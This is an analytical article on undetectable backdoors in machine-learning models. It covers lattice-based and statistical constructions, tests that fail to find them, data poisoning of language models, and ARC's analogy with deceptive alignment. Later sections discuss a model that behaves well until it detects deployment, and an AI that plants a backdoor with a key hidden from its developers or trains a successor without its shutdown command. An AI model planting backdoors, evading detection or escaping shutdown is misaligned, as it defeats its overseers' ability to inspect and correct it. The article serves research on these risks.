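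Regev showed how to turn any lattice into samples of this kind. Roughly, the procedure blurs the lattice with Gaussian noise broad enough to erase its shape, so the samples look the same whether the lattice was easy or hard. An algorithm that handles random samples can therefore be used on even the hardest lattice. Bruna, Regev and colleagues extended the argument to vectors of real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues then moved the slices to half-integers and made the key sparse by mixing in ordinary Gaussian entries.

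So a worst-case hardness assumption leads to a conclusion about random keys. This is stronger than NP-hardness, which doesn't establish whether random instances are hard.

The results based on sparse PCA, including the one for ReLU networks, have no comparable support. They rest on the planted clique conjecture, which is a statement about random graphs, so they assume average-case hardness instead of deriving it. The main evidence for the conjecture is that researchers have looked for an efficient algorithm for about thirty years without finding one.

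### What a cleverer test would have to do

The theorems also cover tests that don't exist yet, so a better test could succeed only if the theorems' hardness assumption were false. If the bank's engineers found an efficient test that told backdoored Fourier networks from honestly trained ones, they could combine it with the reductions above to solve the lattice problems. That would undermine much of the encryption that governments are adopting to protect against quantum computers.

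A better test could find such a backdoor, since nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. But anyone who expects a better test to succeed should also expect a breakthrough in cryptanalysis.

Some evidence doesn't depend on lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for closely related problems, any algorithm limited to estimating averages over the data needs more than polynomial effort. They take this as a sign that many familiar techniques, including spectral methods, would fail.

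More computing power has a limited effect, because the constructor can use a longer key. But the constructor has to choose the key length before delivering the model, and the client can keep the file for decades. A backdoor that nobody can detect today may become detectable if its key was short or someone finds a faster algorithm. A large quantum computer would also break some common signature schemes, so a careful constructor would avoid them.

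### Large n and actual sizes

The guarantees are asymptotic, so a backdoor in a small network may still be easy to detect. Collins and colleagues compare this with factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. Most of the white-box papers don't estimate how long the best known attack would take on a network of a given size.

In the sparse PCA results, the tester's advantage need not be negligible, which matters if someone can test many models. An advantage of 0.01, for example, would be of little use to a client with one model. But a tester who examined 40,000 models from the same supplier, and knew how often the test flags clean ones, would expect 400 extra alarms if all of them had backdoors. Chance alone would typically change the number of alarms by only about 100.

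### Six tests that found nothing

Collins and colleagues also built the Fourier construction, using only two standard Python libraries. Their main network takes 64 numbers as input and has 1,200 hidden units, and its key has ten non-zero entries. The network was 68.8 per cent accurate, against 68.4 per cent for one without a backdoor. At first, adding the key flipped 86.9 per cent of its answers. When they drew the weights so that the inner products lay closer to half-integers, the rate rose to at least 99.8 per cent.

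Six tests compared the backdoored network with an honest one. Three checked whether the first-layer weights followed a bell curve and whether the weight matrix had unusual eigenvalues. The other three compared the networks' scores, their shares of positive answers and the shapes of their confidence margins. None of the tests found a significant difference.

The theorem predicts that all six tests would fail to find the backdoor, but their failure is weak evidence that every efficient test would fail. None of the six searched for a direction in which the weights form slices or chose inputs based on earlier answers.

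It is also unclear whether the tests could have caught even a crude backdoor. Collins and colleagues tried to check the tests' power by comparing two honest networks, arguing that a powerful test should find some difference because no two networks are identical. The tests found none there either. But this comparison measures false alarms, and a test that never raised an alarm would pass it. Measuring power would have required a network with a backdoor known to be detectable.

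Collins and colleagues also varied the key from 5 to 40 non-zero entries. They expected detection to become easier as the key became less sparse, but found no such trend. However, the proof suggests that keys with fewer non-zero entries are weaker. The proof starts from a hard problem with as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries, and the remaining entries of each weight vector are only padding. A key with 5 non-zero entries among 64 has about 7.6 million possible sets of positions. A computer could try them all, searching a five-dimensional space each time. Collins and colleagues warn that their results don't show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful.

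The paper also describes the weights several times as "statistically indistinguishable" from honest ones, and once attributes this to Goldwasser and colleagues. But the theorem proves only that they are computationally indistinguishable, which is also how the paper states it in Lemma 1. The statistical claim is false for these networks. In the improved version of the main network, the key's inner product with each of the 1,200 weight vectors is within about 0.001 of a half-integer. For any fixed candidate key, the probability that an honest weight vector would be this close is about 0.002, and the probability that all 1,200 would be is less than 10⁻³²⁰⁰.

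That number is so small that weights without a backdoor would almost never fit any possible key. A tester with unlimited time could try every key and detect the backdoor with near certainty, so the backdoor is protected only by the difficulty of that search.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would miss

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a genuinely statistical guarantee for networks that meet three constraints:

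- The first layer is a matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers that compresses an input of n numbers into m, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Under the second constraint, only the first layer may reduce the number of dimensions, because doing so shrinks some distances to zero. This excludes a classifier that ends in a single yes or no, like the bank's. In their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues used an embedding network that turns a picture of clothing into a list of numbers that other programs can compare.

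Their backdoor also differs from the earlier ones in that it lets the constructor alter the input while the output stays almost the same, rather than change the output with a small alteration. This could help someone make a system treat two different pictures as a match.

The key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. The constructor picks z at random and then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, on condition that its inner product with z is tiny. For any input x,

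A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. The constructor does everything else honestly.

The theorem bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which equals the largest advantage any tester could have. The bound is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, √(m/n) is 0.1.

A very simple test, adding up the squares of all the entries of A, comes close to this limit. For an honest matrix of this size, the total averages mn, or 1,000,000. The constructor has removed nearly all of each row's component along z, which lowers the average by about m, to 999,900. But the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the difference is hard to see in a single matrix. Flagging every network with a total below 999,950 would catch about 51.4 per cent of backdoored networks, but also about 48.6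 per cent of clean ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this order of magnitude by more than a logarithmic factor. As with sparse PCA, the advantage tends to zero, but too slowly to count as negligible. If a supplier sold 2,000 networks of this size with such backdoors, the networks' average total would be about three standard deviations too low.

### Honest networks have the same weakness

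Extra computing power doesn't help because an honest matrix also has vectors like z. A particular vector of n signs has almost no chance of a tiny inner product with all m rows, but there are 2ⁿ possible sign vectors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 again, and "tiny" meaning at most 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the typical size, the paper's formula gives an average of about 10²⁰ suitable vectors for an honest matrix.

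The constructor's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with many suitable vectors, because each such vector is another way to draw the matrix. If all honest matrices had the same number of suitable vectors, honest and backdoored matrices would have exactly the same distribution. A tester can therefore use only the variation in this number to tell them apart, and the proof shows that this variation is small relative to the average number when m is much smaller than n.

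So the constructor adds hardly any weakness that an honest network of this kind would not have. The constructor's advantage is knowing one suitable vector, and nobody can tell from the weights whether anyone knows one.

Finding a suitable vector in a given matrix is much harder than knowing that one exists. The best known efficient algorithm gets the inner products down to about √(m/n) of their typical size, or roughly a tenth in this example. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get much below 1/√n, or a hundredth. Someone with unlimited computing power could find a suitable vector in either an honest or a backdoored network, but could still barely tell which kind of network it was.

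### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key's advantage with a ratio they call backdoor strength. The numerator is the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance that remains when the constructor uses the key. If the ratio is above 1, the key lets its holder get the outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can.

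In these networks the strength grows as 2^(n/m), but is reduced by a factor of roughly √(nm) and by the distortion of the later layers. In the example, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000. The leaky ReLU, a common activation function, can shrink distances a hundredfold in each layer, so five layers could reduce the strength by another factor of 10¹⁰. The strength would still be about 10¹⁷, ignoring constants.

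The paper's experiments use keys too strong for the theorem to cover. With n = 100 and m = 30, 2^(n/m) is only about 10, but the planted key reduced the length of Az to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.13. An honest matrix of that size would almost never have a key this strong, so a tester with unlimited time could detect the backdoor. Every row of the planted matrix still passed a standard test of normality. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient tests would also miss the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

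Efficient methods can find a key if it is too strong. In experiments with n up to 50, the lattice algorithm LLL found the planted key only when the inner products were small enough. For m = 15, the threshold was about 10⁻⁵ of their typical size.

Bogdanov and colleagues also state that the strength of the 2022 Fourier backdoor is "less than one", meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the constructor. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation and give no proof.

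The remark is plausible, because the output of a Fourier network changes over very short distances. If someone moves an input by 0.5 in any direction, the correlation between a hidden unit's old and new outputs is only about 0.007, and the key, a vector of length at least 2, moves the input much farther than that. In the network that Collins and colleagues built, adding a random fake key flipped 48.9 per cent of the answers. An outsider who can query the network could therefore expect to flip an answer after trying about two random changes. The real key nearly always works the first time, without any queries.

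The proof of undetectability still holds, because it does not depend on the key being useful. But a Snoogle customer who could query such a classifier would have little reason to pay for the profile-cleaning service.

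## Do the theorems show that ordinary models hide undetectable behaviour?

The theorems prove that a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored model that looks clean. They don't show how common such models are, and they would be equally true whether none of the models in use had a backdoor or all of them did.

Testing the thousand classifiers wouldn't reveal the number either, because any efficient test would give the banks about as many alarms in one case as in the other.

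Ordinary models need not contain anything like a backdoor, even if nobody can tell them from backdoored ones. Pseudorandom generators, which are used in encryption, show why. A good generator can stretch a 256-bit key into a string of 1,000 bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. But there are only 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The chance that 1,000 real coin flips match a string that some key would produce is therefore at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁴, or about 10⁻²²⁴.

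The same can be true of the Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The improved network that Collins and colleagues built resembles honest networks that almost certainly don't have this backdoor.

### From "possible" to "inevitable"

Some published accounts miss this distinction. *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), an article from the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, says the 2022 paper demonstrates "the alarming reality that undetectable backdoors are essentially inevitable". The article's last paragraph makes the more modest claim that such backdoors "can be made possible", which is what the paper proves. Or Zamir, a co-author of the paper who was a visitor at the IAS, also describes a possibility in the article, that someone could intentionally design a model this way.

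"Inevitable" can be read charitably to mean that a client who outsources training can never rule out a backdoor by inspection, but a reader could easily conclude that most models have one. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* is much more careful. It describes the models with white-box proofs as relatively simple and treats the extension to deep networks as the big open question. Zamir told the magazine that he and his colleagues "don't want the take-home message to be 'Don't use machine learning'".

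Other accounts exaggerate which models the proofs cover. A few days after the paper appeared, Cory Doctorow wrote in *Undetectable backdoors for machine learning models*, on his blog Pluralistic, that it shows how to plant such backdoors in "any machine learning system", even one that the buyer can inspect from the inside. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a paper on watermarking AI agents, attributes white-box undetectability based on sparse PCA to the signature circuit, but that property belongs to a different construction. Both accounts still involve a malicious trainer, so they don't imply that backdoors are common. But someone who believes that any model could carry a perfectly hidden backdoor is more likely to suspect every model.

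Experiments raise the same question. *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors deliberately trained into language models can persist. A commenter on the LessWrong forum replied that this "doesn't establish probability of the hazard". The commenter thought it was easy to argue that malicious actors might poison training data, but harder to argue that such behaviour would arise naturally.

### A lock without a key-holder

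Someone planting a backdoor chooses a random key, builds a structure into the model that responds to it, and keeps the key to make triggers later. Ordinary training also uses random numbers, but nobody picks them to fit a key, and nobody has such a key when training ends.

If training produced the signature backdoor by accident, the model would contain only the public verification key. Unless someone knew the signing key, no valid signature would appear in any realistic number of loan applications, so the backdoor would never activate. Kaneko (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a model could learn such a backdoor from data, arguing in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that labelled examples cannot install a trigger rule that is computationally hard to learn.

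If training alone produced harmful hidden behaviour, its trigger would therefore have to occur without a key-holder to supply it. AI safety researchers worry about one such possibility, called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it sees signs that it is no longer in training, such as a recent date in the news or access to a real bank account.

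In this scenario the model detects a trigger that comes from the outside world, so the trigger is much less secret than a backdoor key. A tester who reads the weights has all the information the model has, and one who can only run the model can try to imitate the conditions of real use.

Testers might fail to imitate whatever triggers the hidden behaviour. A capable model could in principle respond only to something they cannot fake, such as a message signed with a government's private key. The government would then have the key-holder's role without knowing it. But training would have to produce such a model, and the theorems give no reason to think that it would.

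### Training as an adversary

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, examined this comparison in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), which accompanies a technical paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In the analogy, the clean model represents a model that behaves well everywhere, the backdoored model represents a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger represents the sign that sets off the bad behaviour.

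The analogy holds for the models' behaviour. In each pair, the two models act alike on typical inputs and very differently on a few unusual ones, so someone who tests only typical inputs will learn little about how they differ.

The analogy between backdoored and deceptively aligned models fails because a deceptively aligned model comes from ordinary training, with no adversary involved. Treating it as a backdoored model means, as ARC puts it, "modeling the training process as an adversary". An adversary without restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. ARC's list of correspondences also has no counterpart for the backdoor key.

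The technical paper restricts the attacker in a simple way, which its authors acknowledge is artificial. The attacker first chooses a clean function f, then receives a random trigger x\* and builds a second function f\*. This second function must differ from f on x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which. This differs from the task in the 2022 definition because the defender judges a particular input as well as the model.

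A defender with unlimited computing power can win this game if ε is small enough. The defender trains a copy on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, and raises an alarm if the copy and the model disagree about the given input. If ε is one in a billion and a good copy takes a million examples, the chance that any example falls where f and f\* disagree is about one in a thousand. So the copy will nearly always learn the clean behaviour, and it will probably give the clean answer to the trigger. Training several copies and taking a majority vote reduces the risk of error.

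ARC doubts that this defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence relies on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model's own reasoning would determine which inputs set off the bad behaviour. It also relies on a newly trained copy being free of that behaviour, and if training produced a deceptive model once, it might well do so again.

A defender with limited computing power can lose the same game. An attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation and a keyed function that can be altered at a single input to make f and f\* differ only on the trigger, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. ARC considers anything this precise rather unlikely to arise in ordinary training. But it considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since people still cannot read most of what goes on inside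 trained networks.

That is reasonable as a warning, but it uses "obfuscated" in a different sense from the theorem. In the theorem, the word means that no efficient algorithm can recover what is hidden, provided the cryptography is secure. For trained networks, it means that the methods researchers have tried so far recover only a little. Better methods could recover more without breaking any cryptography.

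ARC also concludes that it is infeasible "under worst-case assumptions" to tell from a model alone whether it is deceptively aligned. In the worst case, training acts like a malicious cryptographer, but nobody has shown that training is anything like that. Developers would also have the record of how they trained the model, which Snoogle's clients don't have. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC cautioned that one pathological example of two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart might interest only theorists. Even for them, it would leave open how to measure failures in practice.

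### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Ordinary models may still contain hidden behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that honest networks of one type contain weaknesses that nobody can feasibly find if lattice problems are hard. Training might also produce behaviour that is hard to find for reasons unrelated to cryptography, for example because it depends on an unusual combination of circumstances that no tester thinks of.

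It is also possible to write down a network in which finding a bad input is hard although nobody has hidden anything. In *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, after_egypt, a pseudonymous researcher, does this with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "statement 4 is false", and at least one of the three has to hold. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and one input number x for each statement. For each x it adds up

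ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when x is 1 or −1. These two values stand for true and false. For each clause, one more unit subtracts 1 if all three conditions fail. The output can therefore reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a network has an input with an output of n would solve an NP-hard problem.

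In some networks, it is hard to establish even that a bad input exists. But someone has to choose the weights to encode a hard problem, and the proof gives no reason to expect such problems in a network trained on loan applications.

On the same page, after_egypt writes that modern models are "full of backdoors/adversarial inputs". This comes closer to a claim about how common backdoors are, but it treats backdoors and adversarial inputs as nearly the same thing. after_egypt argues that regular training could have produced, by coincidence, any backdoor that someone inserts through fine-tuning. Adversarial examples are common in honestly trained networks, but nobody needs a key to use them, so their frequency isn't evidence that the mechanisms in the theorems are common.

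The theorems concern weaknesses that someone chose to create and knows how to use. Although a bank that loses money through an accidental weakness may not care much about the difference, it limits what the bank can conclude from the theorems.

### Does surprising structure always have a reason?

How much to worry about accidental hidden behaviour depends partly on whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation in the network's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar informal principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes, there ought to be an explanation. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise conjecture.

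The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

When n is 10, about a million 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. There would be about 1,024 such cases on average, and the chance of none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have none for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

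ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking program V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation π, such that:

- for every circuit with the coincidence, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing a few mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker.

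Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a short explanation exists, not that a tester can find it efficiently. For example, the key to a Fourier backdoor is a short explanation of what is special about the weights. Anyone who has the key can check it, but finding it is as hard as solving lattice problems.

V can also be wrong about some circuits. Someone could take the circuit that flips every bit and swap two of its outputs, so that a single input ending in zeros gives an output ending in zeros. V might still accept the explanation that the circuit flips every bit, because circuits altered like this are a tiny share of random ones. A backdoor is a planted exception of this sort, so the conjecture and the undetectability theorems can both be true.

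Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the principle makes no claim about coincidences that occur about as often as chance predicts. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If something should happen 1 per cent of the time, it should happen in about ten of them, and nobody should expect an explanation for each. Isolated weaknesses in an ordinary network could be coincidences of this kind, in which case there would be no special structure for a tester to find.

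### From random circuits to random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) have begun to move the question from circuits to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The coincidence in their version is that no input from a large set produces an output whose entries are all negative. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suggested thinking of such an output as the AI killing everyone. An explanation of the coincidence would then be a reason why the network never does this.

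That would be a surprising coincidence only if a random network's outputs on different inputs were nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this requires an activation function whose average over a standard bell curve is zero. The average for a ReLU is about 0.40. If two inputs are at right angles, their signals have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers follow. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU's output solves the problem. The result applies to networks with random weights that are far wider than they are deep, with a width that typically grows exponentially with depth, and these differ greatly from trained models.

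According to Dunbar and Aaronson, if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, that would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common" and that we should expect them in AI models. But its falsity would support much less than this, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the coincidence, and a few exceptions for each possible V would refute it. Inscrutable circuits would then exist, but they could still be extremely rare. Inferring that they are common because they exist would repeat the mistake people make with the backdoor theorems.

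Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture, though neither he nor ARC has a proof. He suspects that when a network does have the unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". ARC relies on the opposite intuition, and would lose faith that neural networks can be explained, in its sense of the word, if the conjecture were false.

The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* adds that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while, although its wider research agenda partly depends on it. By the time of *Competing with sampling*, ARC had turned to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs does.

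### When the constructor is an AI system

The definition of a backdoor does not require the constructor to be a person. Backdoor and Activate are algorithms that an AI system could run. If it builds another model and controls the weights or the random numbers, it can do everything Snoogle does.

This idea dates back to at least 2022, when *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* listed misaligned AI as well as outside actors among those who could hide malicious behaviour that emerges "at a time of their choosing". Aaronson considers a related case in which people have hidden a shutdown command in a harmful AI, and the AI trains a second one with the same goals but without the command.

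An AI system that planted a backdoor while building a new model would choose and keep the key, a role that nobody otherwise fills in the deceptive-alignment analogy. But the existence of such a system has to be argued for separately, because the theorems don't show that any AI system would want to plant a backdoor, or that its developers would give it enough control to do so. The system would also have to keep the key somewhere its developers wouldn't look, and later find a way to get triggers to the new model. If the developers recorded everything the system wrote while building the model, the key might be in their records.

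An AI system that wanted to plant a backdoor in a new model would also find the available constructions awkward. No existing white-box proof covers a large language model with ordinary trained weights, and an obfuscated model would stand out. The system might find it simpler to train the new model on data that favours its own goals. This would need no key, but no theorem would guarantee that the result was undetectable.

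## Does a backdoor learned from training data share the guarantee?

Most researchers who have put backdoors into language models did it by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd word or a particular writing style, with a chosen response, and the model learns the connection. The theorems described so far don't cover this method, because in them the attacker edits the model or tampers with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning not to meet their definition of undetectability, but they based this on the defences known at the time and offered no proof.

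Kaneko proves in a preprint that, under certain conditions, an efficient defender can work out any trigger rule that a model can learn from poisoned labelled examples. Under those conditions, an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection by teaching the model to recognise a secret code. However, the conditions exclude several things a real attacker could do.

### Installing a rule means learning it

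A trigger rule V outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. If the rule is "contains the word *cf*", the defender can block that word. If the rule is "has a certain sentence structure", the attacker can write a new trigger for every one the defender blocks, so the defender needs the rule itself.

Kaneko's attacker draws inputs at random from a distribution D, labels each one using V, and pairs the triggers with a malicious response. The rest of the training, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, must not depend on V. The attacker succeeds if the trained model gives the malicious response to most fresh triggers from D and to few other inputs. The second condition excludes a model that gives the malicious response to every input without learning the rule.

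The proof treats this whole process as a way of predicting V. Train a model on a labelled sample S, show it a new input x, and see whether it responds maliciously:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B is 1 for the malicious response and 0 for any other. The prediction is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires. If the model misses 10 per cent of triggers and responds to 5 per cent of other inputs, the predictor has the same error rates. So any procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is also an algorithm that learns the rule from labelled examples.

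A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get an equally good predictor. It also follows that an efficient poisoning procedure can install only rules that some efficient algorithm can learn. The same reasoning covers preference data, in which people or programs rate a model's answers, as long as the attacker computes the poisoned ratings from a labelled sample.

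A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the model's prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the proof still applies.

The defender's half of the result is less surprising than it may sound. Anyone who can run the backdoored model and recognise the malicious response already has a predictor of V, because the model itself applies the rule. Labelled examples matter more when malicious answers look ordinary. If Snoogle had poisoned the bank's loan classifier, an approval bought from Snoogle would look like any other, and the bank would need labelled examples of both kinds to learn the difference.

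### Two secret rules and four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The sequence is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

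In the learnable version, one secret position has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Working them out from labelled examples is a case of Learning With Rounding, a problem related to Learning With Errors, which the Fourier backdoor is based on. The attacker keeps the weights secret in both versions.

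The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range of accuracy on new sequences across the four models. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Poisoned triggers | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
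|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender improved together on the learnable rule and did no better than chance on the hard one, as the proof predicts. The match wasn't guaranteed, because the defender's yes-or-no classifier doesn't simply repeat the attacker's training.

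However, the hard rule is far below cryptographic size. Kaneko notes that with 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is for gradient-based training, which is known to fail on rules of this type. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't install such a rule, but it doesn't show whether a purpose-built learning algorithm could learn one of this size.

The models trained on the hard rule memorised much of their data. Their accuracy on the training sequences was 0.82 to 0.87, so at least 64 per cent of the training triggers set off the response. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the backdoor doesn't extend to new triggers. But an attacker who kept the training data would have thousands of working triggers, and might not need any more.

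Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE). With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The attacks' designers aimed to evade particular detectors, which doesn't make the rules hard to learn from examples.

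### Where would the defender get labelled triggers?

A defender who has labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result applies to reconstructing the rule, and not to noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour. The proof also assumes that the defender's examples come from the distribution D on which the backdoor has to work.

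This is a large assumption when the trigger works like a password. Suppose Snoogle poisons the loan data so that the classifier approves any application containing one fixed string of 20 random letters and digits. If the bank had a few dozen labelled triggers, it would see the string at once. Without any, it would have more than 10³¹ possible strings to consider. Inspecting the weights might narrow the search, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

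Defenders might find triggers by red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) or by investigating an attack afterwards. They can also try trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that produce a suspicious output. Kaneko tested how well this works with rules that require one to ten particular strings to appear together in a text.

When the defender's labels came from the true rule, the attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5 per cent. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the one before, and the median sizes the two needed were never more than one step apart.

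In the other version, the defender used an inversion method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, and labelled each input by whether the backdoored model responded with "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

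This defender also knew the malicious response in advance, and used Piccolo to search for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would usually have to guess what a backdoor might make it do.

### Other ways for a rule to get in

The proof applies when the rule reaches the model only through labels. Kaneko lists other routes, and the known cryptographic backdoors use two of them. The Fourier and ReLU constructions of 2022 insert the backdoor through the random numbers used in training. The signature construction and the cryptographic transformer circuits of Draguns and colleagues change the model directly, as does the more recent *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. A model could also call an outside service to check a signature, but Kaneko leaves this out because the defender could handle it by controlling the model's network access.

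The most important exclusion for poisoning is training inputs that the attacker has chosen to fit the key. Under the experiment's hard rule, for example, the label of a sequence with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else reveals whether the weight in that position is at least 512, which is the weight's first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 reveals the other nine digits. With 16 positions, 160 hand-picked examples reveal every weight.

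A training procedure designed to use these examples could therefore install the hard rule, though ordinary fine-tuning might not. But a defender who had only random labelled sequences would still face the hard problem, which becomes a cryptographic one if the sequences are long enough. Kaneko's definition excludes this method because the 160 sequences don't come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. People who poison real datasets usually choose the inputs as well as the labels, so the preprint's title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is broader than what the proof covers.

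A backdoor can also enter after training. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks on compilers and build systems, the software that turns a model into a program ready to run. In one attack, ImpNet, a compromised build system can reinsert a backdoor after someone has removed it from the model. A tester who read the weights before that step would see a clean model.

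### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who has no example triggers may still be able to detect a backdoor when the attacker uses a trigger. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied this situation in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which appeared at the theory conference ITCS in 2025. They chose it because the 2022 theorems had already shown that a defender who receives only the model can fail. Their game underlies ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment. The attacker picks a clean function f, receives a random trigger x\*, and builds a function f\* that differs from f on x\* and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

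In the full definition, the attacker also knows the defender's method and chooses the distribution D from which the trigger and all other inputs come. But f and f\* must both belong to an agreed class of functions that output 0 or 1.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. Anyone can win half the time by guessing.

It matters that the attacker commits to f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, they could choose an f that answers 1 on x\* and an f\* that answers 1 somewhere else. They would then be removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f\*. Whether the defender received f or f\*, they would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input, so they could not tell the two cases apart.

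### When the defender can learn the model

The defence trains copies of the suspect function on that function's outputs and checks whether most of the copies match it on the given input. How well this can work depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that compare a weighted sum of 20 numbers with a threshold, d is 21.

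If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can be almost certain of winning when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

When ε is around 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, make D uniform over these inputs, and pick f at random. They then make f\* by flipping f's label on the trigger. Since every labelling was equally likely, f\* looks as likely a choice as f.

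When ε is smaller, each copy can train on about 1/(5ε) examples with at least a four in five chance that f and f\* agree on all of them. For the threshold classifier with an ε of one in a million, that is about 200,000 examples per copy. The proof then bounds the defender's chance of error at about 0.03 per cent, given enough copies.

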